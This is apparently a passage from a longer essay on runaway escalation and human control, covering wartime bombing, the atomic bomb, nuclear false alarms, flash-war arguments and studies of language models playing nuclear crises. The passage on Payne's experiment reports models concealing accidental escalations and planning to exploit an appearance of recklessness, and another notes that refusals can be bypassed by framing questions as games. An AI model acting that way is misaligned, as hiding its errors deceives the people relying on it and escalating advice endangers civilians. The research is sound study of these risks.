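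The Air Ministry picked targets that the crews could hit, though the government could have used its bombers for something else, such as protecting shipping. The day after the directive of February 1942, Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, clarified that crews should aim at built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories. Arthur Harris, the commander usually associated with the policy, took over Bomber Command about a week later. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, calculated that bombing could make a third of the German population homeless within about a year. The scientists Henry Tizard and Patrick Blackett objected that his estimate was five or six times too high, but the campaign went ahead. Britain had few other ways to attack Germany at the time and had already built much of its war industry around heavy bombers.

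After 1942, German retaliation explains little of Britain's escalation, because most of the German air force was busy elsewhere and could no longer match British bombing. The technical explanation had also weakened by late 1944, when the RAF had much better navigation aids and far fewer German fighters to face. In the last three months of that year, Bomber Command still dropped more than half its bombs on cities, despite the directive to put oil first. Harris considered oil a distraction. Portal argued with him by letter all winter but did not replace him.

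In February 1945, British and American bombers destroyed much of Dresden, killing about 25,000 people. Six weeks later Churchill, who had pressed for attacks on cities in eastern Germany, wrote that it was time to review bombing done "simply for the sake of increasing the terror". The RAF ended area bombing in April. Germany was almost beaten by then, so Britain gave up little by stopping, but the decision also shows how easily the government could have restrained Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, earlier.

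American commanders had believed more firmly in precise daylight attacks, but over Japan, cloud and very strong winds made their bombing inaccurate. General Haywood Hansell kept trying, and in January 1945 his superiors in Washington replaced him with Curtis LeMay. On the night of March 9, LeMay sent about 300 bombers over Tokyo at low altitude, loaded with incendiaries. The raid burned about 16 square miles and killed perhaps 100,000 people. Washington had encouraged LeMay to try fire, but he chose the method himself, apparently without anyone asking the president. A general in the Pacific could now decide to burn a capital city, whereas in 1940 the British cabinet had debated whether to bomb the Ruhr at all.

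### The atomic bomb without a German rival

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany would not. The project carried on, which is why writers often use it as an example of a technology with its own momentum.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, was the only scientist to quit the bomb project on moral grounds, according to Holdren's *Retrospective*. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that his doubts began in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When Rotblat asked to leave, security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with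 the bomb's secrets. They soon conceded that the file was worthless, but insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat had asked other scientists why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared that leaving would hurt their careers. According to Rotblat, these scientists had a social conscience and were a minority, while most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Nothing technical prevented any of them from leaving, but secrecy made it harder for them to act together, since Rotblat's colleagues could not learn that he had left in protest.

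The project's purpose may also have changed less than it seemed to the scientists. Arjun Makhijani quotes an April 1945 memo in which Groves says that Japan "is and was always expected" to be the target. In May 1943, the project's military committee had already discussed using the first bomb against the Japanese fleet. The plan was not quite fixed, since Groves recalled in an interview with the television producer Fred Freed (1963) that Roosevelt had asked him in December 1944 whether he could bomb Germany too. But for Groves, who had orders to shorten the war, the German failure was no reason to stop. The project's continuation in 1945 is weak evidence of momentum, because the war it was meant to end was still going on.

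### A boy on a toboggan

Harry Truman became president on April 12, 1945, knowing almost nothing about the bomb. Groves later belittled Truman's part in its use. The historian Peter Kuznick quotes a 1963 article in which Groves describes Truman as "a little boy on a toboggan". On another occasion, Groves said that Truman "did not so much say 'yes' as not say 'no.'" Groves also wrote that the government became more committed to using the bomb as it spent more money on the project.

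Groves explained this commitment to Freed by saying that if the government did not use the bomb, people would ask why it had spent so much, Congress would investigate, and families would blame the president for every soldier who died after the bomb was ready. This reasoning differs a little from the sunk-cost error, because a politician who knows that the money is gone may still fear having to explain the spending. Groves added that he and Truman thought it morally wrong to have a way of ending the war and not use it.

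Historians have found little evidence of a formal decision to drop the atomic bomb. An essay on the history website Not Even Past examines a note of July 31 in which Truman wrote "Release when ready". He was approving a press release, though the note is often taken as his order to drop the bomb. The actual order had gone out on July 25. Groves drafted it, General Thomas Handy signed it, and George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, approved it from the Potsdam conference in Germany. Under the order, which listed four cities, the air force was to drop further bombs as they became ready, so the attack on Nagasaki would go ahead unless someone decided to stop it.

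Even so, leaders changed the plan when they wanted to. Groves's first choice of target was Kyoto, the old capital, because its size would show the bomb's full effect. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, refused on the spot. Groves told Freed that he raised the matter again at least half a dozen times and sent a cable to Potsdam, but Stimson refused each time and Truman backed him. He also admitted to Freed that a "no" from Truman "would have ended it".

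Truman stopped the atomic bombing after Nagasaki. Alex Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* reproduces a memo of August 10 in which Groves reported that the next bomb would be ready within about a week. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to drop the bomb on Japan without the president's express authority. That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the halt because he did not like killing "all those kids". Groves later claimed credit for holding back the bomb, but Wellerstein finds that he was doing all he could to have it ready, and warns that his recollections are very self-serving. That warning also applies to Groves's toboggan image, which presents him as the man who set everything in motion.

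Wellerstein also thinks that Truman misunderstood what he was allowing. On July 25 Truman wrote in his diary that the target would be "a purely military one", and that he had told Stimson to spare women and children. Most scholars do not take this literally, but Wellerstein does. Publishers Weekly's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, a review of his book, reports that Stimson's notes on briefing Truman never mention telling him that civilians would die, and that a sample announcement named the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base". The Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025) summarizes Wellerstein's conclusion that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb and did not fully understand the one major decision he did make. If Wellerstein is right, Truman resembled the person Wiener described, who has an off switch but doesn't know that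 it is time to use it.

Kuznick thinks that explaining the bombing by momentum understates Truman's responsibility. Stimson had warned him in April that such weapons might destroy civilization. Truman could have told Japan that it could keep its emperor, or let Stalin sign the ultimatum, and he tried neither before Hiroshima. Nobody knows whether Japan would then have surrendered, but these were real alternatives. Although the institutions around Truman made dropping the bomb the default, he could have changed that at any time, and he was still responsible for letting the plan proceed.

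### Bill Joy's lesson

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, used the Manhattan Project as a warning in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000. He worried that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves and spread. Joy noted that the physicists had kept working after Germany's defeat, and cited the physicist Freeman Dyson's view that the bomb was dropped because nobody had the courage or foresight to refuse. He feared that researchers would again be carried along by their own success, and proposed giving up some kinds of research.

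The historical record supports half of Joy's account of the Manhattan Project. Many people did leave the question to others, as Rotblat found. But the United States government ran the project in a few enormous plants, and one person could have stopped it. The government had institutional control in 1945 and did not use it. Joy himself pointed out that the new technologies need neither rare materials nor large facilities and that companies develop them for profit, so stopping them would require collective control. His fears about the future therefore rest more on competition among many developers than on what happened at Los Alamos.

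### The gas that armies did not use

Benjamin and many others expected, with good reason, that the next war would be a gas war. Gas had caused more than a million casualties in the First World War, and by 1939 the major powers could all make it. Germany went on to produce about 12,000 tons of tabun, a nerve agent for which the Allies had no equivalent. Yet apart from a few isolated or disputed incidents, no army used gas on a European battlefield in the Second World War. Governments did use it against people who could not retaliate with gas. Italy used it in Ethiopia, Japan used it in China, and Germany murdered millions of Jews and other prisoners in gas chambers and gas vans.

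Law contributed to the restraint, but probably only a little. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, and Britain, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union had all ratified it. But Italy used gas in Ethiopia anyway, and several governments had reserved the right to use it against anyone who used it first. In 1940 British leaders planned to spray mustard gas on the beaches if Germany invaded, whether or not the Germans had used gas first.

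Fear of retaliation did more to deter gas attacks. In May 1942 Churchill announced that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it on German cities, and Roosevelt made a similar threat the next year. Germany had nerve agents, and its experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too. In July 1944, as German flying bombs hit London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on Germany. They advised against it because Germany would retaliate and because high explosives and fire would do more damage. Churchill was annoyed but accepted their advice.

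Both sides in the Second World War feared gas and bombing, but only bombing escalated, so fear alone cannot explain the difference. In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro attributes much of it to the habits of the armed forces. The RAF had built its identity around bombing and wanted to do more of it. Most army officers disliked gas, which depended on the wind and slowed their own troops, and they had not trained or equipped their forces to rely on it. Small incidents therefore had different consequences. When a Polish mine containing mustard gas killed German soldiers in September 1939, Germany did not retaliate with gas. A year later, a few stray bombs on London helped to start a campaign against cities.

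In the Second World War, gas met nearly all the conditions that supposedly make a war escalate by itself. Armies had used it before, factories were producing it, governments had paid for large stocks, and the enemies hated each other. But no organization wanted to use it, and no leader was willing to insist. Clausewitz's reciprocal action, in which each side drives the other to escalate, worked in reverse because each side's restraint gave the other a reason to hold back.

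The balance between technology and human choice was different in the other cases. Technology did much to prolong the war of 1914 to 1918, because industry allowed armies to survive battles that would once have ended a war. Leaders then prolonged it further by demanding more than their enemies would concede, as much out of hope as to justify their losses. In the bombing of Germany, technical limits explain the choice of cities as targets in 1942 but not the attacks of late 1944, which continued because Harris wanted them and Portal would not dismiss him. Sunk costs mattered most in the Manhattan Project, where they gave officials a reason to fear not using the bomb. But they did not bind Truman, who stopped the use of the third bomb when it was almost ready, even though it had cost as much to make as the others.

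## Escalation through warning systems and autonomous weapons

In August 1945, Truman had about a week before the next atomic bomb would be ready. By the 1960s, American and Soviet leaders could expect about half an hour between the launch of an enemy missile and its arrival, and perhaps ten minutes if it came from a submarine near the coast. Both governments built warning systems to use that time. The systems made a surprise attack less likely to succeed, but they also meant a false alarm could start a war.

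### Schelling's burglar

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether fear alone could lead two rational governments into a war that neither wanted. He gives the example of a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar (Schelling, 1980). Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects to be shot, and may fire first in self-defense.

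In Schelling's numerical version of the problem, each side can wait or attack. The table shows how much the side choosing the row values each outcome.

| | The other side waits | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 1 | −0.5 |
| **Attack** | 0.5 | 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides, so two calm governments that understand the table will wait. Suppose there is a chance P that the other side will attack anyway, because of a mistake, irrationality or a hidden preference for war. If we ignore the chance of one's own mistakes, waiting is worth (1 − P) − 0.5P on average, and attacking is worth 0.5(1 − P). If P is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so waiting is still better. If P is 0.6, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2. The two are equal when P is 0.5. Above that, the worried side attacks, and the other side, which can do the same calculation, attacks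 too.

Schelling looked for a gradual spiral, in which each side's fear adds to the other's, but did not find one here. If P is 0.2 for both sides and both know it, each can see that the other has no reason to attack out of fear, so the danger stays at 0.2. If P is above 0.5 for either side, war is certain. As long as both sides calculate correctly and know the same facts, fear either adds nothing to the danger or makes war certain.

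The spiral returns if the homeowner and the burglar might shoot out of nervousness. The homeowner's shaking hand frightens the burglar, whose own hand begins to shake, and the chance that somebody fires goes up each time. Schelling then argued that a warning system could make a rational government behave like a nervous person.

### Two warning systems in a loop

Operators of a warning system may mistake attacking aircraft for seagulls and fail to respond, or mistake seagulls for attacking aircraft and retaliate against a country that hasn't attacked. Better equipment reduces both errors. But with the same equipment, a government that requires less evidence before it responds will miss fewer attacks and respond to more false alarms.

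A government that thinks an attack has become more likely can rationally demand less evidence of one before it strikes back. But this makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival good reason to demand less evidence too. Suppose each side starts with a 1 percent chance of attacking by mistake in a given year, and adds half of the chance it sees on the other side. Both settle at 2 percent, because 1 plus half of 2 is 2. If each adds nine tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 10 percent. If each adds all of it, the chances keep rising. The outcome depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other, just as the microphone's howl depends on how much of its signal comes back to it.

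Schelling also saw that a rival's high alert could instead make a government more careful. An alert rival is harder to surprise, so a mistaken attack on it would be worse for the attacker. He added that a government can even make itself safer by visibly weakening its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or by paying for a better warning system for its enemy.

Paul Bracken, an American political scientist, applied similar reasoning to real forces in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983). He argued that each side's warning network had become so fast and so closely connected to its weapons that the American and Soviet forces were in effect one tightly coupled system. If one side sent submarines to sea as a precaution, the other would soon detect the move and, unsure what it meant, would take precautions of its own, which the first side would detect in turn. Bracken compared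 the danger to the mobilizations of 1914.

There is little evidence that this loop ever ran for long. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide. According to the memoir of the Soviet diplomat Victor Israelyan, the Soviet leaders discussed the alert and decided not to respond. The loop may have run halfway in November 1983, when NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which officers practiced releasing nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed this and advised against raising the American alert in response. A secret American review in 1990 called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because he had not known how frightened the Soviet leaders might be. Historians still disagree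 about how frightened they were.

### The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Three well-documented false warnings show what happened when the systems themselves made the mistake.

| Date | Apparent attack | Cause | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack on the United States | Data for simulating an attack got into the live American warning system | Satellites and radars detected no missiles |
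| June 3, 1980 | Two missiles from submarines, then rapidly changing numbers | A faulty computer chip that cost 46 cents | The numbers made no sense, and the sensors detected nothing |
| September 26, 1983 | One American missile, then four more | Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as launches | A duty officer doubted the warning, and nothing arrived |

The 1979 alarm lasted about six minutes. In that time, fighter aircraft took off, and so did the plane from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Officers at the North American air defense headquarters in Colorado checked the raw sensor data and found no sign of an attack.

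In 1980, a false alarm led bomber crews to start their engines and an airborne command post to take off in the Pacific. The headquarters constantly sent test messages to other command centers to show that the lines were working. The messages had zeros where the number of missiles would go, and a faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Robert Gates, who later headed the CIA, writes in his memoir *From the Shadows* that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was told by phone one night that 220 missiles were on their way, and in a second call that there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was about to call the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates does not make clear which false alarm this was, but it was probably one of those in 1980.

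In 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. It gave the warning its highest level of confidence, according to Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, and the rules required the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to pass it on. He judged the alarm false because he distrusted the system and thought that the United States would never start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Ground radars did not yet have the range to confirm or rule out an attack. Petrov told the BBC thirty years later that he had to wait 23 minutes to be sure.

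### What near misses prove

These cases show that warning systems can report an attack that isn't happening, and that a false alarm can set real forces in motion before anybody corrects it. They don't establish that the world came within minutes of nuclear war. In both American cases, officers rejected the alarm before the president heard of it. The Soviet case is harder to judge, and nobody can test the conflicting views of it. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that one officer could not have started or prevented a war, since the leadership would have wanted confirmation from other sources. The American nuclear analyst Bruce Blair thought that Soviet leaders with only a few minutes to decide might well have retaliated.

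A 1980 report to the U.S. Senate by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater found that in 18 months, 147 signals had been serious enough for American officers to confer about whether they might be an attack. These alarms were not equally dangerous, so it is misleading to count them simply as 147 chances of disaster or as 147 times the checks worked. Most came in quiet periods when nobody expected an attack. An alarm during the Cuban missile crisis would have been much more dangerous, and Sagan found several incidents of that kind.

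The absence of an accidental nuclear war is good evidence against a very high risk, but it hardly helps to distinguish a risk of 1 percent a year from one of 0.1 percent. If the risk had been 5 percent a year, the chance of getting through forty years of the Cold War without such a war would have been about 13 percent. At 1 percent a year it would have been 67 percent, and at 0.1 percent, 96 percent.

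None of the three false alarms became self-reinforcing, and each error stayed within one side's system. In 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter to complain about the danger, but only days later, after newspapers had reported the alarm. For Bracken's loop to begin, Soviet officers would have had to detect the American response and raise their own alert before the Americans called theirs off, and six minutes was probably too short for that. People stopped the errors because they had a second source of information and enough time to check it.

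### The argument for a flash war

The newer fear is that automated weapons will not leave people that time. A "flash war" is a conflict that escalates within seconds or minutes because automated systems on opposing sides react to one another faster than people can intervene. It would be a very fast kind of inadvertent escalation, a rise in the level of conflict that no side intended when it acted. The term takes its name from the flash crash of 2010. Defense One used it in 2015, and Paul Scharre, a former U.S. Army Ranger who had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, made it well known with his book *Army of None* (2018). The argument has four steps:

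1. Whoever reacts faster in a fight has an advantage.
2. Armed forces therefore leave more decisions to machines, because waiting for a person takes too long.
3. Opposing machines react to one another in ways that nobody has tested, since enemies keep their software secret.
4. Nobody has the authority to halt both sides at once.

Defense One describes two countries whose computer networks automatically counterattack intruders. Country A breaks into Country B's network to steal information. B's defenses trace the intrusion and attack A's computers, A's defenses respond, and the exchange spreads to new networks as the old ones fail. An operator in B who notices this could switch off B's counterattacks, but A's would continue. Whichever country stops first is left exposed to the other's attacks, so each may keep going even though both would like to stop.

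Faster decisions give a military advantage in some tasks but not in others. A ship's crew has only seconds to shoot down a missile skimming over the water, so navies have long had guns that can do it automatically. But deciding to bomb a bridge a few seconds sooner rarely helps much.

The second step can happen without anyone formally removing people from the process. Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, an essay written partly by an American battalion commander and a former bond trader, describes a scenario in which an AI system warns a commander that Russian tanks are crossing into the strip of land between Poland and Lithuania and offers several responses. With only minutes to decide and no time to verify the warning, the commander will probably approve one of them, so the approval provides little check on the system. People under pressure also make their own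 mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board for a fighter diving toward them and shot it down, although the ship's computer correctly showed it climbing.

There is no direct evidence from war for the third step. Automated weapons have made fatal errors. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in and around Iraq, running largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen. But no enemy machine was reacting to the Patriots, so the errors did not multiply. The evidence that automated systems can escalate by reacting to each other comes from markets, where programs written by different firms have produced feedback loops that none of the firms wanted. Armies have even less opportunity than trading firms to find such loops in advance. However, limited ammunition would interrupt a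 loop between weapons. Two groups of armed drones that answered each other's fire once a second could exchange 300 shots in the five minutes that a commander needs to find out what is happening, but they would then have to go back for ammunition. The incident could be bloody, but it would become a war only if somebody sent fresh forces, which would take hours to arrive, whereas cyberattacks have no such natural pause.

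The fourth step points to the most important difference from finance, where an exchange can stop everyone's trading because every trade goes through it. In an essay, the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a treaty that would build a circuit breaker into all military AI systems. If the number of fighters, the length of the front or the variety of weapons increased too quickly, offensive operations on both sides would pause, while sensors kept working so commanders could see what was happening. The Center concedes that an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying just below the limit. A more basic problem is that each government would control its own copy of the software and could switch off the pause whenever it expected to gain from fighting on. Such a treaty would need collective control to exist already, although it might help two governments that both want to avoid an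 accident.

### Missile flight times

The flash war argument is weaker for nuclear weapons themselves, because a missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents however fast the computers are. In 1980 the computers already needed only seconds, and making them a thousand times faster would hardly change the time left for a decision. The officers' conference and the leader's choice are also slow steps. A program that analyzed the sensor data more quickly could give a president an extra minute or two to think.

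Governments have also partly chosen this deadline. It matters mainly for missiles in fixed silos, which an attack might destroy before they can be launched. Submarines at sea would survive, so a country that has them can wait to see whether any warheads land. Governments that keep the option of launching on warning accept the risk of responding to a false alarm in order to save their silo missiles. They could extend the deadline without new technology.

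Machine speed would matter more in the conflict leading up to a nuclear decision. Automated systems could fight over drones, computer networks or satellites within seconds. If such an exchange blinded the satellites that watch for missile launches, the government that relied on them might reasonably suspect that a nuclear attack was imminent. It would still have only about half an hour to decide how to respond, with much worse information than officers had in 1979, when satellite data showed that the alarm was false.

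### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Another worry is that leaders will ask AI for advice and the advice will be aggressive. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment so far. Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

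On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both models chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The seven scenarios differed in what caused the crisis. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could last up to 40.

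Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear threats or above, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the model whose action was replaced was told that the change was an accident.

The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached a given level at least once.

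| | Limited nuclear use or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 95 percent of the games. This figure may somewhat overstate how often a side used nuclear weapons, because two of the higher steps are threats, and a model that went straight to threatening cities would count. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. When one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated on the next turn only a quarter of the time.

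Escalation depended heavily on which models were playing and how much time they thought they had. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four of its games against the other models, and when it played itself, neither copy went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and reached the level of limited nuclear use in all of them. Two copies of Claude playing each other without a deadline reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished their game by the seventh.

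### The three all-out wars

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games between GPT-5.2 and Gemini that had a deadline. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a scenario in which each side believes the other is about to strike first. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but accidents twice escalated its actions to all-out war. In one game, it issued a final nuclear warning, and an accident escalated this by one step. In another, it ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident escalated them by three steps, the most the rules allowed.

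Two of the three wars were therefore inadvertent in the narrow sense that the model had chosen a less severe action. But the same accident would have done little harm if GPT-5.2 had been making diplomatic protests. It had escalated so far that it left no room for error. Payne chose the accident rate, so it is not evidence of how often real commands go wrong, and at 5 to 15 percent per decision it is surely far higher than a real nuclear force would tolerate.

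How the models handled accidents is more informative. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The program prompted the affected model to consider telling its opponent, but none said that its escalation had been unintended. Some planned to exploit the impression of recklessness. Their opponents interpreted the accidents as signs of an aggressive character. Petrov, by contrast, suspected a malfunction when he saw what looked like an attack. Payne gives examples of such misreadings but doesn't compare games with and without accidents, so the experiment cannot show how much the accidents contributed to later escalation.

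### How far to trust the games

The game's rules account for part of the aggression. A side that made a concession lost territory unless its rival conceded even more, and a side could win by launching an all-out attack if its rival did not. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the instructions to both models stated that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. One of the two leaders was supposed to be unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. Human players given the same instructions might also have used nuclear weapons, but Payne did not test any.

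Models may also treat a game differently from a real decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study would discuss the same choice as a move in an academic game. The games are therefore a poor guide to how the models would answer a president who asked them plainly. The refusals are not very reassuring, though, because a military planner could easily phrase a real question as an exercise.

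*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) reports a much larger and simpler test. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country was making the decision. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered every question five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent of its responses. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

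Part of the contrast with Payne's 95 percent comes from counting whole games rather than single decisions. If two models each make 15 decisions in a game and have a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon each time, at least one weapon will be used in 45 percent of games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the deadlines, the scoring and the fact that Payne's models were responding to a rival that was also escalating. In the benchmark, a model answers one question at a time about a crisis that someone else has described, so no loop can form. In Payne's game, the two models create the crisis together.

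The benchmark's more worrying result is that the models' answers often changed when a question was repeated. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time, and for about a quarter of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A model whose recommendations change this way is of little use as an adviser in a crisis, even if they are moderate on average. The recommendations also varied by country. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference does not necessarily reflect bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

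Earlier experiments found similar problems with models that are now outdated. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had eight copies of the same model run eight imaginary countries for 14 days. All five models tested escalated to some degree, even when the game began without a conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated a simplified version with a small model. Making the model's output less random reduced the average escalation score by 48 percent, and telling it to think about de-escalation before acting reduced the score by 57 percent. Even with these changes, the countries still escalated somewhat over the 14 days. The effect of such simple changes suggests that much of the aggression in these games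 comes from careless setup, but also that a user who wanted aggressive advice could probably get it just as easily.

The best comparison with people, also fairly old, is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and three OpenAI models simulated such teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, but the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for only 10 and 9 actions, respectively. The models were more aggressive than people in some choices and less aggressive in others. For example, they were more willing to let an AI weapon select targets, but also more likely to order troops to hold their fire unless fired upon. They were bad at imitating different kinds of people, and describing the players as pacifists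 or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Since the game had no nuclear options, it does not show whether people would have used nuclear weapons less often than Payne's models.

All of this is weak evidence about what a government's AI adviser would do in a real crisis, because companies have replaced most of these models with newer ones and a military version would have its own instructions and data. But the experiments do show that a model's restraint in one setting is little evidence of restraint in another. GPT-5.2, for example, looked like a pacifist when tested without deadlines but not when tested with them.

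### Targeting in Iran

Armed forces already use AI to choose targets faster. Maven began as an American program for finding objects in drone video, and the software company Palantir later expanded it into a system for planning attacks. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a November 2026 Newsweek article, reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. That averages one target every 86 seconds, though many people were working at the same time.

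One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The system reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike.

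Maven's use in Iran supports the second step of the flash war argument, because approving targets at that pace may leave a person little time to check them. It does not support the third step, because no public account describes an Iranian automated system that reacted to Maven and caused faster strikes. The American and Israeli governments set the pace of the bombing and could have slowed it.

### Who may launch

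According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine countries with nuclear weapons have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use them: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed the principle at a meeting in Peru.

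Governments give up little by making these commitments, since none is known to want a computer to start a nuclear war. The closest thing to such a computer is Perimeter, a Soviet system that Western analysts believe Russia still maintains. It is meant to pass on a launch order if an attack has killed the leadership, but as far as outsiders know, officers in a bunker still have to take the last step in the launch.

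The promises also cover only the final decision. A president who had ten minutes to decide, and who relied on AI systems for the warning data, the list of options and the estimate of the enemy's intentions, would still have the control that the governments have promised. In 1958 Schelling identified why broader promises are difficult. The danger of a false alarm depends on how much evidence a government requires before it acts, and a rival cannot see that. Inspectors can count missiles and radar stations, but a government can change the threshold in its warning program in a moment, even during a crisis.

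## The claim that technology as a whole is out of control

A reactor or a warning system has operators who might stop it, but nobody operates technology as a whole. Some writers have concluded that technology develops according to its own logic while people adapt to it. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the strongest version of this claim. The political theorist Langdon Winner and the historian Thomas Hughes defended weaker versions, and sociologists known as social constructivists rejected the claim.

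### Ellul and the one best way

Ellul's *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, uses "technique" for any method that people adopt because it is efficient, including bookkeeping and propaganda as well as machinery. He argues that people no longer really choose among techniques. Once they have measured which method works best, they adopt it, and anyone who prefers a slower one falls behind.

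Ellul also argues that technique grows by itself. Every new method makes others possible, thousands of people make small improvements without a common plan, and the damage from one technique creates a demand for another to repair it. He concludes that technical progress is irreversible and grows geometrically. This would make it a self-reinforcing process with no check on its growth. His later book, *The Technological System*, has a section called "The Absence of Feedback".

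But a method can only be best for some purpose, so somebody has to decide what to measure before using measurements to choose a method. The fastest way to build a house, for example, is not the cheapest, and neither may produce the house people would most like to live in.

Ellul's own history also shows people making choices. Before the eighteenth century, he writes, people applied technique in few areas of life, worked as little as they could and made do with a small number of tools. This changed because governments wanted power and merchants wanted profit. James Watt had a working steam engine but was ruined until the businessman Matthew Boulton saw what it could earn. As late as 1848, workers were demanding an end to machinery. Ellul thinks they changed their minds because Karl Marx told them their enemy was the owners rather than the machines, and because their lives became more comfortable.

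In his foreword to the American edition, Ellul wrote that events would take this course only if people failed to assert themselves. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* finds a message of freedom and hope in his other writings and calls it unjust to treat him as a doomsayer. Allowing for resistance makes Ellul more reasonable but weakens his thesis, because a process that people can resist is not determining its own next step.

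### Winner: aims that follow the available means

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) tries to state Ellul's insight without "verbal mystification". When a technology designed for one purpose competes with an informal practice that serves many, the informal practice usually does worse on the single measure that counts, so people replace or rebuild it. They may never notice what else they gave up, such as an innkeeper's handwritten note mentioning a detail of a guest's last visit.

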